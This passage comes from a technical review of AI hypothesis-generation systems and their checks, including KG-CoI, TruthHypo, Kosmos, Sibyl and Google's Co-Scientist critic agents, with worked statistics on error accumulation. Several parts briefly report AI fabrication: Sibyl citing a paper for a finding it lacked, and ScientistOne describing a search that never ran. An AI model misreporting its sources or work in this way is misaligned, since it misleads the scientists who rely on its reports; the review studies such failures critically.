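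Later systems kept the graph and extended the methods around it. *BioDisco* (2025) has several agents revise biomedical hypotheses through rounds of feedback, and *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) builds a graph that spans disciplines. The survey *Bridging data and discovery* sets a more ambitious goal, an agent that updates its own graph as it works. In its example, the agent proposes an alloy, simulates it, adds the predicted properties to the graph and chooses its next experiment. Unless the graph marks those properties as predictions, the agent could later build on them as if they were findings.

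### Checking each step against the graph

KG-CoI (Knowledge Grounded Chain of Ideas) uses a graph to check the reasoning as well as to prompt it. Xiong, Xie and colleagues designed it for the narrow task of determining whether one biological entity stimulates another, inhibits it, or has no relation to it (*Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models*, 2024).

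KG-CoI first searches PubTator3, a graph of relations extracted from biomedical papers, for chains that connect the two entities. An LLM uses these chains to write search keywords, and the system retrieves matching abstracts. A second LLM reads the chains and abstracts and reasons step by step towards an answer. Software then picks out the biological terms in each step and looks up any direct edge between them. A third LLM judges whether an edge supports the step. The hypothesis's confidence score is the share of steps that pass.

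Xiong and colleagues tested this on 300 relations, a third of them "no relation", after removing the answers from the graph. GPT-4o answered 73.3% correctly when asked directly, 75.7% with retrieved literature and 86.0% with KG-CoI. KG-CoI's score fell to 74.7% without the graph but only to 83.3% without the literature, so most of the gain came from the graph.

The check against the knowledge graph is less convincing. Even with KG-CoI, the graph supported only 44.2% of GPT-4o's steps. A step can fail the check because it is false or because the graph lacks the fact. With Llama-3.1-70B, KG-CoI raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.3% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the share of supported steps fell from 35.2% to 30.8%.

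A worked example in the paper also shows that a model can draw an unsupported conclusion from sound facts. Llama-3.1-8B had to relate carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that damages the liver, to the gene SLC17A5. From memory, it answered "inhibit", claiming there was evidence that the gene helps to transport the solvent. KG-CoI then supplied two facts from a knowledge graph, that carbon tetrachloride causes liver failure and that liver failure is associated with SLC17A5, and the model changed its answer to "stimulate", which was correct. But "associated" does not specify a direction, so the same facts fit "inhibit" equally well.

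### What TruthHypo measured

Removing a relation from a graph does not remove it from a model's training data, so some of those correct answers may have come from memory. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, addresses this by splitting the evidence by date. It introduces TruthHypo, a test of 2,024 pairs of entities. For 1,350 of them, several papers published after the models' training data ended had reported a relation. The other 674 had no known relation and were included to test whether a model would invent one. The models could use only graph edges and papers from before 2023.

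The middle column below follows from the precision and recall that Xiong and colleagues report. The last column uses a stricter test than the first because the model must also identify the type of relation correctly.

| Model and sources | Real links found (%) | Unrelated pairs given a link (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory only | 69.6 | 19.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o with graph | 84.9 | 24.9 | 62.2 |
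| GPT-4o with literature | 64.4 | 13.4 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o with both | 89.1 | 27.6 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory only | 98.0 | 95.4 | 43.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B found nearly every real link because it labelled nearly every pair as linked. GPT-4o was more selective, but it proposed more links, both real and invented, when given the graph. With literature alone, it was more cautious and missed over a third of the real links, a drawback when the aim is to find something new. Some of the invented links may prove right, since "no known relation" means only that the database doesn't record one. The four models tested all date from 2024, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

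The paper also introduced KnowHD, which splits a model's reasoning into single claims and has an LLM judge whether the graph or the literature supports each one. The share of supported claims is the hypothesis's groundedness score. For GPT-4o-mini with both sources, accuracy on chemical and gene pairs was 61.0% overall and 72.8% among hypotheses that scored above 80%. Choosing the best-grounded of five attempts raised the model's average accuracy across all pairs from 59.9% to 63.4%.

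The effect was smaller for open-ended hypotheses. Two experts compared 54 pairs in which one hypothesis was much better grounded than the other, and they picked the better-grounded one as more likely to be true 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Xiong and colleagues found that some of the highly grounded but wrong answers only paraphrased the supplied text and proposed nothing. A system that selects for groundedness will tend to favour such answers, because a restatement of a source is easy to support.

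### How errors build up along a chain

An average over steps also hides how a chain fails. If four of five steps have support, the score is 80%, but the conclusion may depend entirely on the fifth. For a chain to hold, every link in it has to hold. If each of n links is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all are right is pⁿ. For five links at 0.9 each,

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

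Ten such links give 0.35. To be 90% sure of a five-link chain, a system needs links that are each about 98% reliable.

Real links are seldom independent. If several rest on the same misread paper, they tend to be right or wrong together. With five links at 0.9, the probability that all hold can be anywhere from 0.5, when the errors never coincide, to 0.9, when they always do. A chain with a false link can also reach a true conclusion by luck. For an experiment, 0.59, the probability if the links are independent, would be an excellent chance of success. The problem arises when the assistant reports the conclusion as known or uses it as the first link of another chain.

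Kosmos, a research assistant from Edison Scientific, provides some evidence on where such assistants are least reliable. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works for up to 12 hours on a given dataset and research goal. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Its agents share findings through a structured record, and every statement in the final report cites either a paper or the code that produced the result.

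The developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the cited code or papers. Experts marked a statement as supported if they reproduced it or found evidence for it in the literature, and as refuted if the check gave a different result.

| Type of statement | Accurate (%) | Number of statements implied |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5 | 55 |
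| Literature | 82.1 | 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9 | 19 |
| All | 79.4 | 102 |

Synthesis statements, in which Kosmos interprets its results in light of the literature, were accurate much less often than its other statements. Some decline is expected. If a synthesis needed one correct analysis and one correct literature claim, and these failed independently, both would be correct about 70% of the time. The observed accuracy of 57.9% suggests that combining them adds further errors. But only 19 statements were evaluated, of which 11 were correct, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 77%, so the extra error is only a reasonable guess. New interpretations may also be harder for an expert to confirm.

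One of Kosmos's successes includes a conclusion that goes beyond its data. Mitchener and colleagues gave it measurements from the brains of mice that had been cooled, a treatment that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that the precursors of nucleotides had fallen while finished nucleotides had risen, and inferred that the cells were recycling old material. Its figures for the 15 most affected substances matched an unpublished human analysis almost exactly. It then ruled out the alternative, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch, because the amounts of finished product did not track the raw materials for that route. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the cells were making it, and Mitchener and colleagues accept that this conclusion cannot be definitive. A reader who followed a citation to the code would find a correct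 calculation, but it would not settle whether the cells were making nucleotides from scratch.

### Keeping only the steps that earlier steps support

One remedy is to delete weak steps before anyone sees them. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim separately and removed the doubtful ones, which works for a list of facts but can break an argument. In one algebra problem, step 2 gave a second expression for the slope of a line and step 3 set the two expressions equal. The filter deleted step 2 but kept step 3, which then referred to an expression that was no longer there.

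Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. An answer is coherently factual if each step is deducible from the steps before it, the question and a body of accepted facts. They leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need further explanation for a schoolchild.

An LLM first splits an answer into claims and draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The system then gives each claim a risk score based on five other answers to the same question, with a higher score for claims that rarely recur in them. It picks a risk cutoff and removes every claim above it, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. A lower cutoff makes the remaining argument safer but shorter.

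The designers set the cutoff using conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning rough scores into guarantees. Suppose they want 90% of filtered answers to be free of errors and have 99 old answers marked by hand. For each one, they find its breaking point, the lowest cutoff at which a false or unsupported step gets through. They sort the 99 breaking points and set the cutoff just below the tenth lowest. A new answer fails only if its own breaking point is lower than that. If the new answer is the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the bottom ten.

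In general, for an accepted error rate α,

P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α.

With m marked examples, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1) if the dependency graphs are good and every unfiltered answer contains an error. This upper bound keeps the filter from deleting more than it needs to.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the old and new questions together would make no statistical difference. It also holds only on average, so a system can meet a 90% target overall and still fail on most questions of one difficult kind.

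On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. GPT models made errors on 28% of the problems unaided. When asked to fill the gaps in an answer filtered at α = 0.05, they made errors on 10% with this method and 26% with the older filter. But GPT-4o had trouble drawing the graphs for long arguments, and the graphs were nonsense for biographies, where facts do not follow from one another. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) continues research on the approach.

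This method is hard to apply to scientific hypotheses for two reasons. A hypothesis can't be deduced from what is known, so a strict filter would delete it along with the mistakes. A designer would have to filter only the premises, then add the hypothesis afterwards, labelled as unproven. The harder problem is exchangeability. The marked examples must come from questions that people can already answer, and questions at the edge of a field probably differ in kind. The 90% that the theorem guarantees for mathematics problems is therefore probably not guaranteed for these questions.

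### Sibyl: quotes, tiers and human gates

*Sibyl*, which Rangelov presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a system of the same name that reads a scientific literature and writes falsifiable predictions. The system relies on records and human decisions instead of a statistical guarantee. Its first subject was X-ray binaries, pairs of stars in which a neutron star or black hole pulls matter from its companion and gives off X-rays.

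The pipeline first collects papers and fetches their full text where it can. A small, cheap model scores the abstracts for relevance. A larger model then reads the papers and extracts claims, and it must store the exact sentence from the paper for each claim. An audit then checks the quote, the type of object studied, the origin of any formula and the sample size.

Another agent compiles the claims into a wiki of 38 articles. A claim with three or more sources counts as established, and one with fewer is a candidate. A person must approve this knowledge base before the system continues. An agent then looks for gaps in the wiki and writes predictions, each with a mechanism and the conditions that would falsify it. One prediction was that neutron stars with stronger magnetic fields are fainter at radio wavelengths. A survey that found strongly and weakly magnetised stars equally bright at those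 wavelengths would falsify it. A person must also approve the predictions, and the software cannot skip either approval step.

The mistake human reviewers caught most often at these gates was the superficial analogy, in which two claims share a term but describe different physics. The word "burst" could cause this mistake. Some X-ray bursts are nuclear explosions on the surface of a neutron star, while others come from matter falling inwards irregularly. A system that joined findings about the two would produce an A–B–C argument in which B meant two different things. Every quote would be genuine, and because the inference depends on form, software that matches terms could not detect the error.

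Rangelov tested Sibyl by having it make predictions from papers published before 2015 and comparing those predictions with later papers. A companion paper, also titled *Sibyl*, reports that the system extracted over 11,000 claims from 14,400 papers and made 60 predictions. Later work confirmed 11 (18%) and refuted or weakened 4. Another 22 were only partly testable, and 23 had not been tested.

Some of this success relied on papers from after the cutoff, which were in the background material for 4 of the 11 confirmed predictions. The strictest filter lowers the rate to 12.5%. A more basic problem is that Sibyl runs on Claude models, whose training data extend well beyond 2015, so restricting the papers does not remove later astronomical findings from the model. TruthHypo's date split avoids this by using only findings newer than the models. Rangelov calls the results preliminary. Without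 comparisons to random pairings and a human expert, which are still to come, it is hard to tell whether 18% is good.

The audit, which verified 62% of 4,921 claims, is more informative about the controls. The quote rule seems to work, since only 2% of claims had a quote that did not match the paper. A more common problem was a genuine quote about the wrong type of object, such as the wrong kind of star. This affected 24% of claims, mostly because the search had included papers on other subjects.

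The quote rule and the audit both missed one fabrication. While writing its predictions, Sibyl cited a real paper for a finding that the paper did not contain. This was discovered because another prediction cited the same paper for an incompatible finding. Sibyl now checks for such conflicts every time, but the check can only catch fabrications about papers that Sibyl cites more than once and describes inconsistently.

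### When three sources are really one

The three-source rule assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose one team estimates that an X-ray binary is 10,000 light years away, and two later teams use that figure to calculate the object's intrinsic brightness. All three papers now contain the same distance. Sibyl could store an accurate quote about the right object from each, and no two citations would conflict. The distance would enter the wiki as established, even though only one team had measured it. If the true distance is twice as great, every brightness calculated from the published figure is too low by a factor of four.

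Counting copied papers as independent evidence overstates confidence in a result. Suppose a paper is four times as likely to report a result when the result is true as when it is false, and the odds start out even. Three independent papers raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of the papers copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%, and ten more copies would not change them.

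Copying of this kind is common enough that it can undermine a three-source rule. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers, so the rule would have accepted it. TruthHypo has a similar weakness, since it kept a relation if more than one article reported it.

A better rule counts measurements instead of papers. For each claim, the system would record whether the paper made the observation or repeated it, and trace repeated claims to their origin. Sibyl's newest version already separates a paper's own findings from restatements, although Rangelov added this to keep later results out of the test. Several analyses of the same telescope data would add some support because they check one another's calculations, but they share any fault in the instrument. Rangelov also plans to compare thresholds of two, three and five sources, but the comparison will be of little use unless the system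 first removes repeated claims. Under this rule, the distance in the example would have one source and would remain a candidate until someone measured it another way.

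## Review of hypotheses by critic agents inside the system

Sibyl stops twice so that a person can approve its work. This is manageable with 60 predictions, but a system that generates hypotheses continuously soon produces more than anyone has time to read. Many designers therefore put critic agents between the generator and the scientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest published accounts of such a system. It describes Co-Scientist, a hypothesis generator that Google built on its Gemini models. Google released a preprint in February 2025, and the peer-reviewed article appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

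Google DeepMind (2026) describes the search for the right idea as a significant bottleneck in science. If software makes ideas easy to generate, much of the bottleneck moves to deciding which ones are worth testing experimentally, so the critics matter at least as much as the generator.

### How a hypothesis moves through Co-Scientist

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the goal into a plan that lists the scientist's constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. It may contradict established knowledge if the contradiction is stated and justified. This is looser than Sibyl's rule of building on an approved set of claims and leaves more work to the reviewers.

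A Supervisor agent then divides the work among six kinds of agent.

| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The goal, search results and earlier feedback | New hypotheses with proposed experiments |
| Reflection | A hypothesis and, for most reviews, relevant literature | Reviews of its correctness, quality, novelty and safety |
| Proximity | All the hypotheses so far | A map showing which ones are similar |
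| Ranking | Two hypotheses at a time | A winner for each pair and an updated rating |
| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | New hypotheses that repair, combine or simplify them |
| Meta-review | All the reviews and ranking debates | Feedback for the other agents and a final overview for the scientist |

The agents work in a flexible order. The Supervisor regularly counts the hypotheses awaiting review and checks which methods have produced good ones, then decides where to use more computing time.

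The Evolution agent never overwrites a hypothesis. It enters its revised version into the ranking as a new competitor, so a bad revision does not destroy a good original. This precaution is useful because an LLM may invent a mechanism to fill a gap in an argument. It only works if the Ranking agent ranks the original above a revision that is more detailed but worse.

The Meta-review agent improves the other agents without retraining them. It looks for recurring patterns in the reviews and debates and writes advice, which the system adds to their prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for existing drugs that might treat amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys motor neurons. In the example, a candidate drug cannot cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain, but only 90% of reviews mention this. The Meta-review agent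 would find the recurring criticism and tell the Reflection agent to check for it every time. Gottweis and colleagues write that this ensures later reviews address the problem, but a prompt instruction only makes that more likely. The same process could also spread a mistaken criticism to every later review.

### What each review can reject

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. Its initial review is quick because it uses only the model's memory and no tools. This review can discard a hypothesis that repeats a famous idea, contradicts a basic fact or looks dangerous. For example, it should reject the claim that a drug changes gene transcription in mature red blood cells. But it cannot detect that someone published the same idea last month. It may also discard a good hypothesis because the model's memory is wrong, before a search could correct the error.

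A hypothesis that passes gets a full review with web search. To judge correctness, the agent looks for papers that bear on the hypothesis's assumptions and reasoning. To judge novelty, it lists the parts of the idea that are already known and assesses what remains. It can reject a hypothesis because an experiment has contradicted one of its premises or because someone has already tested the hypothesis. But Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, so this review can miss earlier work behind paywalls and most negative results.

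In deep verification, the agent splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and splits those again into smaller ones. Suppose the hypothesis is that drug D, an imaginary arthritis tablet, slows ALS by blocking enzyme E in motor neurons. It assumes that:

- D reaches the spinal cord;
- D blocks E at the concentration it reaches there;
- E is active in patients' motor neurons;
- E helps to kill those neurons.

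The agent rewrites each assumption so that it makes sense alone, for example "D, taken by mouth, crosses the human blood–brain barrier", and judges it separately. This makes the agent less likely to overlook a weak assumption because the overall hypothesis is persuasive. If an assumption is wrong, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it. The hypothesis as stated fails if D cannot enter the nervous system, but if the only error is an unsuitable mouse strain in the proposed experiment, the Evolution agent can replace the strain.

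Judging assumptions separately can miss cases where two of them hold individually but not together. For example, D might block E only at high doses and be safe only at low ones. The last assumption, that E helps to kill the neurons, raises a different problem, because nobody yet knows whether it is true and the experiment is meant to find out. The agent must therefore distinguish assumptions that evidence contradicts from those that nobody has tested.

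The observation review looks for puzzling results in published experiments and asks whether the hypothesis would explain them better than existing theories do. For example, if enzyme E were unusually active in a rare group of patients whose ALS progresses quickly, the hypothesis about drug D would help explain it. According to Gottweis and colleagues, this review often finds nothing important. When it finds a supporting observation, the agent adds it to the hypothesis. The review is therefore better at strengthening a hypothesis than at rejecting one, and LLMs are good at explaining almost any result after the fact.

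The simulation review is a simulation only in the sense that an LLM works through the mechanism or experiment step by step and predicts what could go wrong. For example, it might predict that drug D would break down in the body before the planned measurement. This can expose a badly designed experiment with very little effort. But Gottweis and colleagues base the method on the assumption that leading LLMs may have formed an internal model of how the world works. The predicted failure is itself a hypothesis, and an assistant that reported it as a simulation result would be fabricating evidence.

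The Reflection agent also adjusts its reviews as it learns which faults recur, and scientists can add their own reviews. The article does not report how many hypotheses each type of review removed, or how many of those were good ideas. Google's August 2026 extension of Co-Scientist adds modules intended to reduce fabrication in finished papers, but these reviews are the main safeguard in the *Nature* version.

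### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

The Ranking agent ranks the surviving hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. For highly ranked hypotheses, an LLM simulates a scientific debate over several turns before choosing a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single comparison that takes less compute. Similar hypotheses are compared more often than dissimilar ones, and new or highly ranked hypotheses get priority.

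Each result changes the hypotheses' Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the standard formula for A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1,200. Against an opponent rated 1,400, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 0.24, so it should win about 24% of such matches.

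After the match, the system updates the rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that controls how quickly ratings change. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the newcomer would rise to about 1,224 if it won and fall to about 1,192 if it lost. An unexpected win moves a rating more than an expected loss does.

The 24% is an estimate of how likely the judge is to prefer a hypothesis, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true. In chess, the rules determine who won, but here an LLM chooses the winner. A tournament of 50 false hypotheses would still produce a winner. No rating counts as a pass mark, either. Adding 500 points to every hypothesis's rating would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so a rating of 1,600 only has meaning relative to the others in the same tournament.

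LLM judges can also have position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge chose the first of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time, appearing first would be equivalent to an advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 Elo points. Random ordering would cancel this out over many matches, but a new hypothesis may have been in only a few. Running each match in both orders would remove most of the bias but require twice as many comparisons. Co-Scientist uses debate instead for its top-ranked hypotheses.

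An Elo rating also reduces a hypothesis's strength to one number. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more original, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C has better support. No set of ratings can represent all three preferences. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has such limitations but consider it a good approximation for ranking.

Gottweis and colleagues used the ratings to study whether Co-Scientist improves when it runs for longer. For 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, they divided the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system produced them. Later groups had higher ratings, both for the best hypothesis and for the average of the top ten, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. But they caution that the system awards these ratings itself, without independent ground truth. The Meta-review agent also tells the generators which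 patterns win and lose debates. Later hypotheses might therefore be better science or just appeal more to this judge, and the ratings cannot show which. Agents that run on the same model may also share its mistakes.

As a partial check, biomedical experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary LLMs on 11 research goals without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (most preferred) to 4 (least preferred). Random ranking would average 2.5, so with only 11 goals this could easily be chance. The experts also rated it highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Four LLM judges, two of them from OpenAI, preferred Co-Scientist on a slightly larger set of 15 goals, so the preference isn't peculiar to Gemini, though it doesn't show that the hypotheses are correct. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable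 conclusions will require larger studies.

### What each agent contributed

Gottweis and colleagues also ran ablations on the separate agents. Several of these ablations used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the Reflection agent recognised correct answers. AUC is the probability that the agent scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1.

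| Component | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the Reflection agent | Novelty score of already published ideas, out of 10 (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Search for the Reflection agent | Correctness score of the same ideas, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Search for the Reflection agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Meta-review feedback | AUC on the team's own dataset | 0.521 | 0.597 |
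| Meta-review feedback | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Evolution | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution | Automated quality score of hypotheses | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Search greatly improved the agent's judgement of novelty. Without it, the agent rated published ideas as fairly new, presumably because it did not remember the papers. This confirms that the initial review, which has no search, judges novelty poorly. However, the two novelty scores come only from old ideas. An agent that rated every idea 2 would do just as well on this test, so a full evaluation also needs new ideas.

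Gottweis and colleagues conclude that search prevented the system from hallucinating hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. The novelty scores support only the narrower conclusion that search stops the agent from mistaking old ideas for new ones. The ideas in this test were known to be correct, so the scores don't show that search helps the agent reject implausible ideas.

The higher correctness score probably overstates the benefit for new hypotheses too, because a search can find a paper that supports a published idea, but no such paper exists for a new one. On GPQA, where the agent must work out whether an answer is right, search raised the AUC by only 0.008. Even with search, the agent would score a correct answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. On the team's own dataset, its performance was close to guessing before the meta-review feedback and still weak afterwards.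 The Reflection agent can therefore help scientists avoid repeating published work, but its approval is only modest evidence that a hypothesis is true.

Replacing a simple comparison with a debate made the ranking of high-quality hypotheses more accurate and reduced position bias. Gottweis and colleagues give no figure for either effect, so it is hard to judge whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. The tests used Gemini 2.0 models, and a newer model would probably score higher, though they have not shown by how much.

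### Laboratory tests and the people who chose them

A judge can prefer a hypothesis that an experiment would show to be wrong. Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave its 30 top-ranked candidates to expert oncologists, who chose five that they expected to affect important pathways in the disease. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in culture. The other two, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect on the cell line for which the article shows results.

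Binimetinib was especially potent. A concentration of 2 nanomolar halved growth in some leukaemia cells, while halving growth in a non-leukaemic control line took far more. But an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit when leukaemia patients with certain mutations took the drug alone. Other treatments had already failed in most of these patients, and Co-Scientist suggested giving binimetinib earlier in treatment. The cell results are compatible with that suggestion but don't test it, because cells in a dish have no treatment history comparable to a patient's.

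The team then asked for candidates with no previous preclinical evidence in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist produced the ranked list without human feedback, but experts again chose the three drugs to test. KIRA6 worked, while nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little or no effect on MOLM-13 cells.

KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. Co-Scientist's novelty review found that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, but it found no studies of KIRA6 for this purpose, so it rated the hypothesis as moderately novel. This is more useful to a scientist than a yes-or-no verdict because it separates the known target from the new choice of drug. The earlier work on IRE1α makes the hypothesis plausible, and the experiment tests whether KIRA6 has the expected effect.

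Gottweis and colleagues take this example as a sign that the system is reasonably well calibrated in judging novelty. One case cannot establish calibration, which would require comparing many of the system's novelty ratings with experts' judgements.

The laboratory result needs some care as well. The drug's IC50, the concentration that halves cell growth, was:

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nM) |
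|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemic control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive as the control cells, which is the kind of difference a treatment needs. But NOMO-1 cells were only slightly more sensitive than the control, and the other two leukaemia lines were less sensitive. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This new hypothesis is reasonable but rests largely on one cell line. MOLM-13 was the least sensitive line, so the failure of nanvuranlat and leflunomide in MOLM-13 cells does not rule out an effect in KG-1a.

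The team also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, an effect greater than the separate drugs would predict. Five were synergistic in the MOLM-13 cell line and three in KG-1a, but only two in both. One of those two, palbociclib with selinexor, seems a better choice for further study than a combination that was synergistic in only one cell line.

None of these results gives a success rate for all the hypotheses that Co-Scientist generates. The three successes out of five came from drugs that had passed the system's own ranking and then an oncologist's selection. Experts may have removed many bad ideas or passed over some good ones. The samples are also very small, so even if the five drugs were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, and for one success in three it would run from about 1% to 91%.

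The experiments don't measure how well the critic agents work, either. For that, a laboratory would need to test some hypotheses the agents rejected and some they approved, without letting experts choose within either group. If both groups succeeded equally often, the reviews would not be improving the choice of experiments. This comparison would be more informative than another tournament, and it would be practical for drugs in cell culture, where a test takes only days.

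Co-Scientist has also succeeded in other fields. In liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of its top-ranked hypotheses about proteins that control gene activity. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis in laboratory-grown liver tissue. In microbiology, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by using tails from different viruses. Researchers had already found this in experiments but had not yet published it. This is the best evidence here that the ranking can identify a true hypothesis, but it is a single case that the researchers chose because they knew the answer.

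Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both Co-Scientist and Robin mainly tested straightforward hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that disease". These hypotheses are easy to check in the laboratory. Good results with them don't show how well critic agents would judge a long causal argument, where errors from separate steps can accumulate.

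For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing candidates at the end. This selection took little time compared with a laboratory experiment, and it added a judgement that did not come from the model that wrote the hypotheses. According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both intend a scientist to remain involved.

### A critic in the meeting and a reviewer at the end

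The Virtual Lab, from James Zou's group at Stanford University and its collaborators, organises its agents as a research team. A Principal Investigator agent leads specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and a Scientific Critic attends their meetings. The specialists speak in turn, the critic points out errors or missing details, and the Principal Investigator summarises the discussion and asks further questions. In one-to-one meetings, the critic comments on a specialist's work and the specialist revises it.

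The critic therefore acts while the team is still planning, when a mistake is easy to correct. It gives advice instead of a score, so its objections may be lost if the Principal Investigator ignores them. The team used this process to design 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratory tests found two with promising binding to newer variants. As with Co-Scientist, these tests assessed the complete workflow, so they cannot show how much the critic contributed. Recording each objection and the team's response would at least let a scientist see which objections the agents left unresolved.

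The automated reviewer in Sakana AI's AI Scientist reads a finished machine-learning paper and fills in a review form like those at major conferences, with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject. The system combines five separate reviews into a final one to reduce the effect of a single erratic review.

This design has an advantage over a tournament because its developers could compare its decisions with those of human reviewers. In their 2024 test on 500 papers submitted to the conference ICLR, the automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 66% for people in a separate study of conference reviewing. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so accepting everything would score 50%. The automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for people, but it was less likely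 than people to reject a good paper.

That balance would suit a tool that suggests papers for a person to read, but it is risky for a final check, where a bad paper that passes may be published. Conference acceptance also reflects a judgement about quality and interest and does not prove that the results are right. Because the reviewer reads the paper and not the code, it could easily approve a paper like *ScientistOne*'s, which described an LLM-guided search that the program never ran.

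## Errors that internal reviewers share with the system they review

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer combines five reviews because any single review may be erratic. This works if the reviews contain errors on different papers. If they all come from one model that has learned something false, all five can approve the same mistake, and their agreement makes the paper look better checked than it is. Internal review therefore helps only if the reviewer's errors differ from the author's or the reviewer has evidence that the author lacked, such as another paper or the output of the code.

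Suppose three critic agents each miss a false claim 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose they act as one reviewer for a share c of the time and independently for the rest:

P(all three miss) = c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2³.

Out of 1,000 false claims, the panel would let through 8 with c = 0, 104 (10.4%) with c = 0.5 and 200 (20%) with c = 1. More critics would hardly help. With c = 0.5, a panel of ten would still miss 10.0%, because half of the time the other nine critics only repeat the first one's verdict.

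Even a 20% miss rate for each critic may be too optimistic. The false claims that reach an internal reviewer are ones the author model rated as plausible, and a critic running on the same model may rate them the same way. Suppose half of these claims are slips, which each critic independently misses 20% of the time, and half come from an error shared by every copy of the model, which all the critics miss. Three critics would then miss 50.4% of the false claims.

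Independent critics also raise more false alarms. If three critics each wrongly object to 20% of true claims, and one objection is enough to reject a claim, the panel rejects 48.8% of true claims. A panel of varied critics therefore needs some way other than voting to find out which objections are right.

### A model checking its own work

In the simplest form of internal review, a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, credits a 2023 system called Self-Refine with formalising this loop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues, soon challenged it, finding that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The survey concludes that self-correction gets worse, especially in smaller models, when the critic shares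 the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning.

The survey also notes that self-criticism cannot supply a fact the model lacks. A second reading may catch an arithmetic slip, but it will not reveal a failed trial that was missing from the training data. Search can supply such facts, which is why Co-Scientist's Reflection agent judged old ideas so much better with search than without it. But if the author and the critic send similar keywords to the same collection, they will mostly retrieve the same papers. The critic's search is more useful if it targets results that contradict the draft.

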